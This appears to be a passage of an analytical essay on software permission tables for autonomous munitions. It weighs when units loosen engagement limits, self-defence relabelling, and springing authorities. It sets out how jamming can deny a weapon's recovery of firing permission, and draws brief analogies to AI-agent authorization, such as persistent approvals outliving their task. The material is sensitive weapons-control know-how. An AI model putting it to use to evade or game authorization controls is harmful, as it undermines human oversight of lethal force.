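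| Patriot, after the F/A-18 | Every engagement | Air Force | ROE | Approval was too slow for ballistic missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | Arming | President, through released codes | Coded device in the weapon | Commanders feared delay; Minuteman codes allegedly all zeros |
| HIMARS in Ukraine | Long-range missiles | US government | Reported modification of the launcher | Policy changed and the lock had to go |
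| Long-range strikes in 2025 | Targets inside Russia | Defense Secretary, then theatre commander | Approval and targeting data | Ukraine could seek other missiles and data |

No operator broke a lock in any of these cases. The closest is the Minuteman story, in which the organisation responsible for the codes allegedly chose a useless one. This is some evidence that designers of a permission table should worry at least as much about its owners as about its users, though armed forces would be unlikely to publicise a successful break-in.

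The cases also give only limited support to the view that hardware is safer than procedure. The Navy's submarine safety programme, which Scharre discusses as a model of reliability, is largely procedural. Inspectors check critical components against technical specifications, and any departure must be corrected or approved by the proper authority before the boat sails. The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, but has lost none certified under the programme. The restriction on Patriot's automatic mode was also procedural, but it lacked a comparable system of repeated checks.

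### Software that changes every week

A drone's recognition software may change between inspections, unlike a submarine's valves, and this is the biggest difference between the older weapons and the ones a permission table would have to control. In an April 2026 paper, the US policy group ARI notes that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then code, so engineers can trace why an input produced a particular output. Machine-learning systems learn their rules from data, and their accuracy can fall sharply in places unlike those in the data. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly over Germany or Russia.

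An update to such a model could change what a permission allows in practice, even if its wording stays the same. Suppose the theatre commander has authorised attacks on tanks, and an update raises the number of tractors the munition mistakes for tanks from 2 in every 1,000 to 20. The table still lists tanks with the same confidence threshold, but the battalion now has permission to use a weapon that is ten times as dangerous to farmers. Each entry should therefore name the software version for which the commander approved it. When the version changes, the permission would lapse or fall back to a stricter value until testers had measured the new error rates.

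Frequent changes also make interactions like the one behind the F/A-18 shootdown harder to find. A weapon with 20 settings has 190 pairs to test. If an update changes one setting, testers need to recheck 19 pairs, which software can probably do overnight. A change to the recognition model may affect nearly everything. Some failures will also involve three or more settings. A force that updates every week will have to automate most of this testing and accept that it cannot cover every combination.

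The Aegis practice of running new doctrine with the key at red would transfer well. After an update, the munition could fly over the area unarmed and record everything it would have attacked. The battalion could then compare the list with the previous week's. Such a flight would quickly show an operator if the weapon had started selecting tractors as targets, but it would not show how the software responds to an enemy that has not yet appeared.

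The inhibit should not depend on the software it is meant to stop. Scharre describes how Knight Capital, a trading firm, switched on a new automated system in 2012 that failed to register completed trades and kept repeating them, at more than a thousand a second. Knight had no kill switch, and it lost $460 million in the 45 minutes its engineers took to stop the system. A keyed switch on a launcher would prevent a similar failure before launch, but it would not stop munitions already in the air. Those would need an independent timer or some other means of stopping them on board.

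Central control can spread mistakes as well as prevent them. Copies of the same software tend to make the same error, whereas people given the same confusing picture may make different ones. If a theatre headquarters sends a bad entry to every battalion, every munition may have the wrong setting within minutes. Releasing each change to one unit first would limit the damage, though it would leave neighbouring units with different settings for a while. Units can also miss an update, as the Patriot battery did when it went without its Mode 1 codes.

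ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the requirement, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. In effect, the law would set a minimum delay and reserve to certain commanders the right to shorten it. The older cases suggest that the delay would do little without better information. The Patriot crew had about a minute before firing at the Tornado, and the captain of the Vincennes had more than three minutes.

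## Why do units press for settings to be unlocked, and what has followed when they were?

After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews had to request permission to fire at ballistic missiles that could land before the answer came, which gave them a strong reason to want that authority back. Units also press for wider authority when targets keep escaping, when the approving headquarters is overloaded, or when superiors want more strikes. Politicians sometimes take up their complaints.

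Delay matters most with fleeting targets. Suppose half of all rocket teams drive off within ten minutes of firing, half of the rest in the next ten, and so on. A battalion that approves a strike in ten minutes still catches half of them. If the request goes up to a division and the answer takes 30 minutes, only one in eight is left. After an hour, only one in 64 is left.

The wait also grows as fighting intensifies, even if each decision takes no longer than before. An officer who needs ten minutes for each request can handle six an hour. If eight arrive every hour, the backlog grows by two an hour, and after three hours a new request waits an hour before anyone looks at it. Headquarters could add officers, but letting battalions decide for themselves is quicker.

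An intelligence unit with a daily target quota also has a motive to seek wider target classes or a lower confidence threshold, even when it faces no danger or delay. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reports that the Israeli air force went through much of its list of vetted targets within days in October 2023. Five officers described encouragement to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

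Some users don't wait for permission: soldiers in Ukraine have altered commercial drones to remove limits that the manufacturers built in.

### The case for unlocking

Bryant, a retired US Air Force master sergeant who directed air strikes for troops on the ground, defends delegating strike approval in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). Approval for a planned strike can take hours or days, and weeks for the most prominent targets. He argues that those procedures suit planned operations, but that troops fighting a well-armed enemy cannot wait for them. If they have to wait, he says, enemy fighters survive to attack again, and American and allied soldiers die.

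Delegation also need not weaken the rules. Bryant writes that whoever approves a US strike must positively identify the target, confirm that the ROE allow the strike, reduce the risk to civilians and apply the law of war. On this view, a major who takes over the decision from a general must apply the same tests. The major may even apply them better, because a company that has watched a courtyard all morning knows that children play there, while the general may see two minutes of video.

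A lock can increase harm to civilians if it prevents a unit from using the most suitable weapon. A New York Times investigation (Khan, 2021), carried on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, examined the Pentagon's own files on civilian casualties. In one case in Mosul in 2016, a bomb aimed at one car hit three cars and killed three civilians, partly because the official who approved the strike was saving more precise weapons for other targets.

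Overly tight limits can also make troops hesitate. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn (2016), a US Army lawyer, warns that such limits can weaken a unit's ability to defend itself and discourage initiative. Corn considers undisciplined force just as dangerous because it undermines a mission's legitimacy, and thinks either mistake can lead to strategic failure.

The arguments for unlocking settings are most persuasive when a unit is under attack and can see the effects of its weapon. They are much less persuasive when the target will be in the same house tomorrow, because the unit then loses only time by asking for permission.

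### Hegseth and the critics

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has made a much broader version of the argument. According to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, he told a gathering of generals and admirals in September 2025 that US forces don't fight with "stupid rules of engagement" and promised "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters". He used the phrase "stupid rules of engagement" again at a Pentagon briefing in March 2026.

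Just Security replies that Hegseth sees ROE as a junior officer would. The soldier reads only the prohibition on a pocket card, while the reasons for it may appear only in documents several echelons higher. The soldier therefore has no way of telling whether a rule that looks stupid is actually sensible.

*Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do*, a Military.com article, accepts that bureaucratic ROE can endanger troops and lose opportunities. It adds that troops often complain about ROE because the rules are complex, change often or are not properly explained. Unlocking a setting fixes none of those problems. A screen that shows a company its current limit, who set it and when it expires might fix some of them without changing the limit.

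### Israel's orders of October 2023

The simplest way to loosen a limit is for its owner to raise it. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen began an attack that killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. Hours later, at 1 p.m., Israel's military leadership issued an order authorising mid-ranking officers to attack thousands of militants and sites that had not previously been priorities. In each strike, the officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians.

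Israeli protocols had four levels of risk, which allowed no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten or up to 20. The order made the highest level standard. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, Kingsley reports, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that they would hurt no civilians. The limit was sometimes five deaths and rarely ten. Strikes now needed approval from senior commanders only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school, and the commanders regularly gave it. Senior generals, or sometimes politicians, approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that each endangered more than 100 civilians.

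Late on 8 October a second order limited cumulative harm by capping the number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day. Twenty-five strikes endangering 20 civilians each would have reached the cap. Military officials described it as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. The leadership removed it two days later. A unit under pressure for results may likewise treat any ceiling in a permission table as the expected value.

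The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, shows how much the practice changed. Before bombing his house in 2014, Israeli forces phoned two neighbours and then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 they struck without warning, killing al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war, more than in the following eight months combined. In October 2023 alone, the monitoring group Airwars counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to a Times figure repeated in Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. That was almost five times as many as the group had documented in any comparable period anywhere. The Israeli military acknowledged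 that its rules of engagement had changed but said its methods had consistently followed the law. It called the conflict unprecedented and cited Hamas's tunnels and practice of hiding among civilians.

The estimates that officers compared with the new limit were often crude. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers then typically assumed that people had left each building at the same rate. Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war and three-quarters of the sector's residents appear to have left. The estimate is ten, below the limit of 20. If relatives from other streets have moved in, the true number may be 40 again, but a software lock on expected casualties would still allow the strike.

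Some of the loosening was temporary. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises the Times's finding that from November 2023 the military halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in attacks on low-level targets. The rules were still far more permissive than before the war. A lock on these limits would have made no difference on 7 October, because the people who would have controlled it gave the order to loosen them.

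### US delegation in Iraq and Syria

The United States loosened its rules more gradually during the war against Islamic State. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that critics complained early in the campaign that President Obama's strict rules were slowing progress. In 2016, shortly before Obama left office, the military relaxed its procedures and gave commanders on the ground more authority to approve strikes. The campaign then moved through Mosul and, in 2017, Raqqa, where civilians lived close to the fighting.

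According to Khan, the kind of strike changed along with the approver. Planned strikes, whose targets were vetted by several working groups and sometimes filmed by analysts for weeks, became less common. The overwhelming majority of strikes in the campaign were "dynamic", meaning that a strike cell (a remote operations centre) found and attacked the target within minutes or hours. Planned strikes generally had a computer estimate of civilian casualties. For a dynamic strike, particularly if friendly troops were in danger, the cell might rely on a quick look at a video feed, sometimes only seconds of footage.

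This weakens Bryant's argument that delegation leaves the tests unchanged. The officer still had to identify the target and weigh the harm to civilians, but often with much less evidence. A permission table could address this by attaching conditions to the delegated authority. For example, a battalion could approve a strike by itself only after ten minutes of continuous video, unless its own troops were under fire.

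The Pentagon reviewed civilian casualties from its air strikes of 2015 to 2017 and concluded in a 2018 summary that delegating target engagement authority "did not directly cause" any increase. Bryant cites this conclusion against the Times. It is the best evidence for delegation, but it has two weaknesses. It addresses only direct causation, so delegation could still have increased casualties indirectly by leading to faster strikes on thinner evidence. Also, according to Khan, almost all the findings of Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who worked on the study, were cut from the report.

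### Self-defence as the faster route

A limit can also lose its effect without being reworded if units describe their strikes as something it doesn't cover. Unit self-defence is the obvious label to use, since no higher commander can withhold it.

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016) reported that the strike killed 42 people and that the military disciplined 16 service members. According to the summary by CENTCOM, the US command for the region, the crew mistook the hospital for its intended target, an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away.

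The ROE allowed the strike only to protect US forces and their allies. Bangor Daily News (2016) reports that the American ground commander authorised it after hearing machine-gun fire in the area, though the compound showed no sign of a hostile act or hostile intent. The commander justified the decision as self-defence. PBS quotes investigators as calling the strike "a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist". The people who requested and authorised the attack never saw either building.

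Kunduz is weak evidence of deliberate relabelling, because investigators found that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital, and the commander may have believed in the threat. It does show how easily the exception can be used, since one person who could not see the target only had to assert that a threat existed. The crew had also taken off without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. A software exception for self-defence should therefore leave the no-strike list in force, and the weapon should be unable to launch without a current copy.

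Talon Anvil, a secret US strike cell that at times had fewer than 20 members, operated against Islamic State from 2014 to 2019. Officials told The New York Times that on numerous missions the cell avoided the procedures for planned strikes by claiming self-defence, even when the target was far from any fighting. According to NationofChange's *Talon Anvil, Task Force 9 and the terrible cost* (2021), which draws on the Times report, the military had labelled about 80 per cent of strikes in Syria as self-defence by 2018. Some pilots refused to drop bombs on questionable targets, and Air Force analysts sometimes argued with the cell about whether the people on the screen were fighters or children.

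Several current and former senior special operations officers denied a widespread pattern of carelessness. Stars and Stripes reports that General Stephen Townsend, who led the campaign in 2016 and 2017, blamed civilian deaths on "the misfortunes of war". The accusations come mostly from anonymous officials, but these officials had worked with the cell on hundreds of strikes, and their accounts agree.

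Bryant disputes what the 80 per cent would mean. Under US rules, self-defence covers partner forces as well as American ones and has no fixed distance limit. He gives three examples of proper self-defence strikes on targets miles from friendly troops: gun trucks closing in, artillery within range, and a known enemy commander who is coordinating further attacks. The first two are convincing. The third could apply to almost any enemy commander at almost any time, and if planning an attack is enough to justify a self-defence strike, the slower procedure would cover little.

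Corn's explanation, which doesn't depend on bad faith, is that the self-defence rules in the SROE grew out of Cold War guidance for naval forces and apply ideas about national self-defence to small units. As the US view of anticipatory self-defence broadened, so did the rules for a platoon. The pressure of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then blurred the difference between defending a unit and attacking an enemy.

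If one button in the software sends division a request that takes six hours to answer, and the button beside it is labelled "self-defence" and works at once, units will tend to press the second in doubtful cases. A high share of self-defence strikes wouldn't prove misuse, because partner forces in daily combat need defending. But the weapon could record what the target was doing and how far it was from friendly troops, so that reviewers could distinguish cases like the gun trucks from cases like the parked car.

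### The reporting on Lavender

Changing a technical threshold can also weaken a limit without anyone announcing a new rule. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, reported that an Israeli system called Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Its sources, anonymous intelligence officers, said that the score needed to make someone a target changed over time. One said that on days when they were short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold.

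The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants and that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence. If that is right, the system did not produce a score that could have been lowered.

Kingsley's report supports part of the +972 account. Lavender was one of several databases of suspected militants, which sometimes contained outdated entries. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing them talk about involvement in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

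The claim that units treated a listing as confirmation is therefore better supported than the claim about a moving threshold, which seems to rest mainly on +972's sources. But dropping the second check can have much the same effect as lowering a threshold. Suppose a list of 1,000 names includes 100 mistakes, and a human check catches 80 of them. Without the check, 100 wrong people remain on the list instead of 20, though nobody has changed a setting. A lock can protect a threshold, but it can't verify that an analyst listened to a phone call before clicking "confirmed". At most, the software could require a second source and record what it was.

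### When Israel raised the approval level

Israel instead tightened control over strikes in August 2026. A ceasefire had been in force since October 2025, but Israeli forces were still striking Hamas members beyond the Yellow Line, the boundary of the part of Gaza that Israel controls. On 4 August, Israel's Army Radio reported that all strikes in Gaza would need approval from the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir. A division commander's approval had previously been enough, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Gaza strikes to require chief of staff's approval amid policy changes*.

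The reason, Yehoshua (2026) reports in *Israel restricts targeted killings in Gaza amid dispute over withdrawal, Hamas disarmament*, was that the Board of Peace, the international body overseeing the Gaza plan, had asked Israel to stop attacks for two weeks so that negotiators could finish their talks with Hamas. Targeted killings now needed the political leadership's approval as well as Zamir's.

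Under the new rules, units that saw armed men deep beyond the Yellow Line had to request approval from higher command and wait. Units could still deal with threats on their own authority. "If there is a threat to his forces, he fires without asking," a senior officer said of battalion commanders in *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'* (Ben Kimon, 2026). The same officer dismissed the idea that the new rules put troops at risk.

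The officers complained about lost opportunities. One recalled targeted killings every day, sometimes several a day, and said things happen quickly "when you do not have to ask too high up". Another pointed out that Hamas would notice the quiet, and assumed it would start rebuilding.

Strike numbers fell sharply. *New Gaza restrictions* (Yehoshua, 2026) reports totals from military sources of 790 targets struck and 514 militants killed since the ceasefire began, or roughly two and a half targets a day. The pace had risen in the two weeks before the change. There was one strike in the 48 hours before the Army Radio report, and the senior officer then described several consecutive days with none. *Israel targets Hamas leaders again after two-week lull* (Jeffay, 2026) counts the pause from the late-July agreement with Hamas. However, the military announced that it had killed a Hamas commander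 on Saturday 1 August, so the gap in targeted killings was closer to ten days.

The higher approval level probably explains only part of the fall in strikes. Politicians had ordered a temporary halt to targeted killings, which would reduce strikes regardless of who had to approve them. Army Radio also mentioned a general decline in the number of targets.

Outsiders cannot establish whether the army asked for permission to strike. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF holds back strikes on Hamas terrorists in Gaza* quotes defence officials who said that government policy had cost them chances to strike. Senior political officials called this "a complete lie" and said the army had not submitted a single targeted killing for approval that week. Both sides could be partly right if commanders stopped sending requests they expected to fail. Green Shaulov (2026), in *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened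 near ceasefire line*, reported a similar dispute in June, when field commanders said troops near the ceasefire line had orders to use arrest procedures instead of lethal fire and the army denied any change. A permission table that logged every request and every change of ceiling would settle most such disputes.

The military soon began to use the word "threat" more broadly. On 11 August it announced that troops had fired on a sniper near the line. *IDF troops fire on Hamas sniper near Gaza ceasefire line* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes this as the first publicly announced strike under the new rules. A sniper is clearly an immediate threat. The next day, with Zamir's approval, Israel killed the commander of a Hamas cell in Beit Lahia. The military again cited an immediate threat, but *IDF strikes Hamas cell in Gaza's south* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that the commander was nowhere near the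 line and posed no such threat. The army justified the strike by saying he was planning future attacks.

Zamir approved the Beit Lahia strike, so nobody used the label to avoid the rule. But if a battalion commander had described the strike as the army did publicly, the battalion could have carried it out without asking anyone. That description is also very close to Bryant's third example of self-defence.

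A second strike followed on 13 August, against a cell in Khan Younis. In *Israeli military begins a new thrust in Gaza, witnesses say*, al-Mughrabi (2026) reported that Israeli tanks advanced beyond the Yellow Line in central Gaza in November. The Jerusalem Post's *In first since ceasefire, IDF enters Hamas-controlled Gaza with tanks* quotes the military's stated purpose for this advance into Hamas-held territory, to "remove threats". Three months earlier, the word had referred to a sniper within sight of the line.

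### What the casualty figures can show

Civilian deaths rose after several of these limits were loosened, but they would probably have risen anyway, because commanders tend to loosen rules when fighting intensifies. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes in open country under a limit of five expected civilian deaths per strike, and kills four civilians. It then enters a city, raises the limit to 20 and carries out 400 strikes that kill 120. Total deaths have risen thirtyfold, and deaths per strike have risen from 0.04 to 0.3. The per-strike rate adjusts for the larger number of strikes but not for the greater risk to civilians in a city.

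In the Israeli case, it is especially hard to separate the order's effect from the war's, because both began on the same day. The tightening in November 2023 is little help, because the military was also saving ammunition by then and a week-long truce interrupted the fighting. The Airwars count is more informative than the total death toll because it concerns the number killed in single strikes, which the order of 7 October directly allowed to rise. The total also includes fighters, and Gaza's health ministry now puts it at more than 73,000, according to PBS.

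Lewis found that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly in every year that Talon Anvil operated and was ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. A rate is a better measure than a total, but Islamic State's cities were harder places to bomb than much of rural Afghanistan, so the terrain may explain some of the difference.

Afghanistan in 2009 offers a cleaner comparison. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of the NATO-led force, tightened the rules for air strikes in populated areas that year, while the United States was sending in many more troops. Later US military analysis, cited in the Military.com article, credited the directive with helping to reduce civilian casualties from airpower. More fighting would normally increase those casualties, which strengthens the case that the directive helped. It is still a single case, and a fall in civilian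 casualties from airpower doesn't show what happened to troops who went without air support.

Changes in how deaths are counted can also look like changes in harm. The US military has acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths from air strikes in the campaign against Islamic State. Khan obtained 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, and Khan found that officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. Visits to a sample of strike sites turned up hundreds of uncounted deaths. Lawfare notes that Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, had already conceded that the Pentagon needed to fix its casualty reporting, after an earlier Times report on a strike at Baghuz in Syria. If the Pentagon did fix it, the official figures could rise even while its strikes became safer.

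A force could learn more by looking at the strikes that its old limit would have blocked. In the invented example, suppose 60 of the 400 strikes in the city had estimates between six and 20, and those 60 killed 80 of the 120 civilians. The higher limit then allowed strikes that killed 80 people, whatever else changed that summer. It might have raised deaths by less than that, because commanders might have attacked some of the same targets with smaller bombs under the old limit.

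To make that comparison, the force would need to record the estimate and the ceiling for every strike, which software can do automatically. It would also need to find out how many people each strike killed. Eleven officers told the Times that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilian dead, even when it reviewed a strike.

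## What happens when there is no time or no link to ask for permission?

A unit may be unable to ask a higher headquarters for a wider limit because it is under attack and has no time, or because the enemy is jamming its radios. Unless the designers of a permission table plan for these cases, the existing limit stays in force.

### A defensive mode or a general override

Under US rules, no higher commander can withhold unit self-defence, so the software needs a way to bypass its locks. One option is a defensive mode, a fixed set of wider permissions that headquarters approves in advance and the commander on the spot can always switch on. For the fictional loitering munition, this mode might for ten minutes allow attacks on armed vehicles within a kilometre of the unit without fresh human confirmation. The other is an emergency override, which lets the commander bypass any lock immediately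 and answer for it afterwards.

The main advantage of an override is that it covers attacks nobody foresaw. But it also lets a commander under fire change settings unrelated to the attack, such as the boundary that keeps the munition out of a neighbouring country. A defensive mode is easier to test, because engineers can fly the munition in that mode before deployment and measure how often it picks the wrong vehicle. They cannot do this for every combination of settings an override might produce.

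A force could have both a defensive mode and an override. The defensive mode would be broad enough that units rarely needed the override, which would relax only one limit at a time. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a similar restriction for hospitals, where emergency access opens the smallest set of patient records relevant to the emergency and leaves a trail for auditors. Likewise, a commander who overrode the list of target classes could add a class but not expand the area of operation. Neither the defensive mode nor the override should lift the no-strike list.

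A mode that only shoots down incoming drones and rockets endangers far fewer people than one that attacks whoever launched them. The Cipher Brief, in an article on Ukraine's front line, argues that requiring human approval for every intercept during a mass drone attack can lead to more deaths, civilian and military, than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second under rules set beforehand. That is a good argument for leaving such a mode on permanently around a base. It applies less well to a mode that attacks vehicles or people, which a person should have to start. Even the intercept-only mode relies on software to identify incoming objects correctly, and Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado.

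### Could software tell defence from attack?

Incoming fire, distance and time are signs of an attack that software can measure fairly well. A munition's defensive mode could, for example, become available only if sensors near the unit have detected gunfire or explosions in the last three minutes, and cover only targets within one kilometre.

| Situation | Result of the test | Is it self-defence under US rules? |
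|---|---|---|
| Riflemen fire on the unit from 400 metres | Mode opens | Yes |
| A mortar crew shells the unit from 5 kilometres | Stays shut for that target | Yes |
| Men set up a machine gun facing the unit but have not fired | Stays shut | Probably, if the threat is imminent |
| A friendly company nearby is firing at a range | Mode opens | No |
| The unit attacks a village and the defenders shoot back | Mode opens | Partly, though the unit is also pursuing its mission |

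Changing the numbers helps with some rows and makes others worse. A radius of five kilometres would include the mortar but cover 25 times as much ground. It would be better to use a radar that traces shells back to their launch point, and add a small circle around that point to the permitted area. The machine gun is harder, because a microphone cannot detect hostile intent.

Sensors also can't establish who is shooting at whom. The American commander who authorised the Kunduz strike had heard real machine-gun fire, so a test for gunfire would have allowed that attack. A unit on the offensive nearly always draws return fire, so under the last row of the table, it would get the defensive mode in almost every battle.

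For these reasons, the commander's declaration should probably activate the mode, while the sensors record what they detected for later review. Letting the sensors veto the declaration would in effect withhold self-defence in the machine-gun case. The distance limit should stay firm, though, because relying on a declaration alone would reproduce the loophole that officials described at Talon Anvil. If the munition can compare the target's position with the live positions of friendly troops, a distant target requires an urgent request or a recorded override.

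### Authority that begins when contact ends

Two kinds of lost contact call for nearly opposite rules. If a company loses contact with its headquarters but still controls its munitions, a human commander is on the spot and can see what is happening. If a munition loses contact with the company, only software is left to control it.

In the Marine Corps Gazette (2025), Valentine, a US Marine Corps lawyer, imagines a captain whose company is isolated on a sparsely populated Japanese island with anti-ship missiles and anti-aircraft batteries. The base lost contact with higher headquarters two days ago, and a fishing trawler offshore is emitting signals that interfere with its communications. The marines receive death threats by text message, and armed aircraft pass overhead. The captain has to decide what to do without any new authority or any way to ask for it.

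Valentine argues that US delegation is slow and "communication-reliant". It developed while American forces dominated communications and a junior commander could call back for advice or approval. Valentine proposes "springing" authorities, which headquarters approves in advance and which take effect only when the unit is cut off and other conditions are met. Navies already prepare responses in this way. The conditions might include how long contact has been lost, warnings of enemy action and the likely effects on civilians.

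A permission table could hold such an authority as a dormant entry. For the fictional munition, the entry might raise a battalion's ceiling for time since human confirmation from 15 to 25 minutes. It would take effect if the battalion had had no contact with its brigade for six hours and its own radar had detected an attack in the last hour. The higher ceiling would apply only to armoured vehicles in a named valley and would end after 12 hours.

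Valentine argues that training and the attached conditions can make up for captains' inexperience, and that isolated units would act at cross purposes even more if nobody had given them conditions to work within. Valentine also argues that these authorities add no risk of escalation beyond what the self-defence rules already create. That is convincing only for authorities that stay close to self-defence, which would add the least to what captains can already do.

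The enemy also has some control over when a unit is isolated. If loss of contact were enough to widen a permission, the trawler could widen it by jamming, perhaps hoping the captain would then sink something and give its government a pretext. The dormant entry therefore needs a condition that jamming alone cannot satisfy, such as an actual attack. Valentine suggests declassifying some conditional rules to deter an enemy from provoking isolated units, but publishing the conditions would also show the enemy how to meet or avoid them.

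An expiry time matters more for permissions of this kind than for ordinary ones because nobody can revoke them while the link is down. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) documents what can happen without one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user chooses persistent approval for a command, Codex stores a rule that lets a matching command run in a different project without a new request, even though the user had only one task in mind. A battalion that moved to the next valley with an old unlock would have the same problem, so the entry should specify the place as well as the time. The munition should also use its own clock, since an enemy who can fake satellite navigation signals might otherwise delay the expiry.

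### Devitt's advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes an advance control directive, which a commander would use to authorise an autonomous system's actions beforehand for a set period in which people cannot intervene. The system might be acting too fast for them, be out of contact, or be so slow that no one could keep paying attention, like an underwater drone crossing an ocean.

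Control directives are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before signing one, a commander would work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists. The simulation would slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones so that the commander could consider each at a human pace. The directive would describe the system and its operating conditions, the authorised missions and parameters, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep. Devitt tentatively suggests that higher commanders should understand the directives of everyone below them and accept ultimate responsibility, which would fit a permission table organised by echelon.

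A care directive carries little weight if the patient consented to it after one hurried conversation or on misleading information. By the same reasoning, a commander who has seen only part of the test results cannot properly take responsibility for what the weapon does.

Devitt acknowledges that care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some groups, such as patients with dementia, but much research has found no link between them and the outcomes that matter. Clinical conditions change quickly, and patients and doctors rarely discuss enough of the possibilities. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it will not develop new preferences about the agreement.

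This is only a partial answer, because in a hospital a relative or doctor can see when the patient's illness is nothing like the one the directive anticipated. A munition out of contact has nobody to make that judgement. Its directive therefore has to be much narrower than a patient's, listing the situations it covers and instructing the munition to stop attacking in all others. Devitt's less controversial examples are of this narrow kind: robots searching tunnels for trapped miners, a torpedo sent to disable a ship, and automated defence against cyber attacks. Devitt argues that a justified weapon ought to have a directive, but does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

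### When the munition itself loses contact

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a rule for munitions that cannot ask for permission in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A loitering munition may lose its datalink and reliable satellite navigation while smoke and decoys obscure its view. Its software correctly restricts what it may do. The link may then briefly return, or a target track may hold steady for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading looks good, an enemy who controls the interference can influence when the weapon is allowed to fire. The permission may also switch on and off repeatedly, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

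Oktenli's principle is that permission should shrink at once and return only on lasting evidence. The process has four parts:

- For each kind of action, from navigating to attacking, the designers define the evidence that must be present.
- If required evidence fails, the munition loses that permission immediately. It regains the permission only after good evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these.
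- The restored permission holds only for the evidence that earned it. If the target track, the navigation fix or the software version changes before the attack, the permission lapses.
- Testers attack the recovery rule with pulsed jamming, decoys and stale data, and plot what the weapon was permitted to do throughout.

Designers of AI agents for office and computing tasks have arrived at similar rules. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) ties each human approval to the exact context and versions that the person reviewed. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tests a rule that requires an agent to have several good observations in a row before it gains authority, and resets the count to zero when the software restricts the agent. The choice of rule substantially changed how long restriction and recovery took.

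A little arithmetic shows how strongly interference affects recovery. Suppose the munition checks its evidence once a second and needs k good readings in a row. If each reading is good with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of readings before permission returns is

E = (1 − p^k) / ((1 − p) × p^k).

With k = 10 and 90 per cent of readings good, the munition recovers in about 19 seconds. If jamming spoils half the readings, recovery takes about 34 minutes, longer than many small munitions can fly. A jammer that sends one well-timed pulse every nine seconds would prevent recovery while staying silent most of the time.

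Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy who knows that jamming narrows a weapon's permissions will jam continuously to create a sanctuary. He replies that the enemy is attacking sensors and links anyway, and that leaving the weapon with full authority would not defeat the jamming but would let it attack on bad evidence. He thinks it is better to let the weapon keep a useful minimum of functions under jamming. It might still navigate, keep a track, relay data or return to a set area, and it might still be allowed to attack some target classes if several onboard sensors agree.

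The reply is right about full authority, but the enemy still has a sanctuary. Slow recovery stops the enemy from choosing when the weapon may fire, but it also makes it easier for the enemy to prevent the weapon from ever firing. The useful minimum limits the loss, since a munition that keeps tracking a command post can pass the position to an artillery battery later. If the battery is out of range, the command post is safe for the time being. That loss may be acceptable, especially near civilians, but commanders should know about it when they choose the recovery time.

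*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) discusses the same weakness under the name "authority-denial attacks", in which an adversary repeatedly provokes a system into giving up its permissions. It recommends separating confirmed failures, such as a message that fails a cryptographic check, from ambiguous signs that need corroboration before the system reacts. For the munition, that would mean only a short list of evidence could trigger immediate loss of permissions.

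The surviving set of actions might look like this for the fictional munition.

| Action | Link lost | Link and satellite navigation lost |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate, observe and keep a track | Yes | Yes, with a wider safety margin |
| Attack a target that a person has already confirmed | Yes, until the confirmation expires | No |
| Attack a radar that is transmitting | Yes, inside the permitted area | No, because the munition cannot verify the area |
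| Attack a newly found vehicle | No | No |

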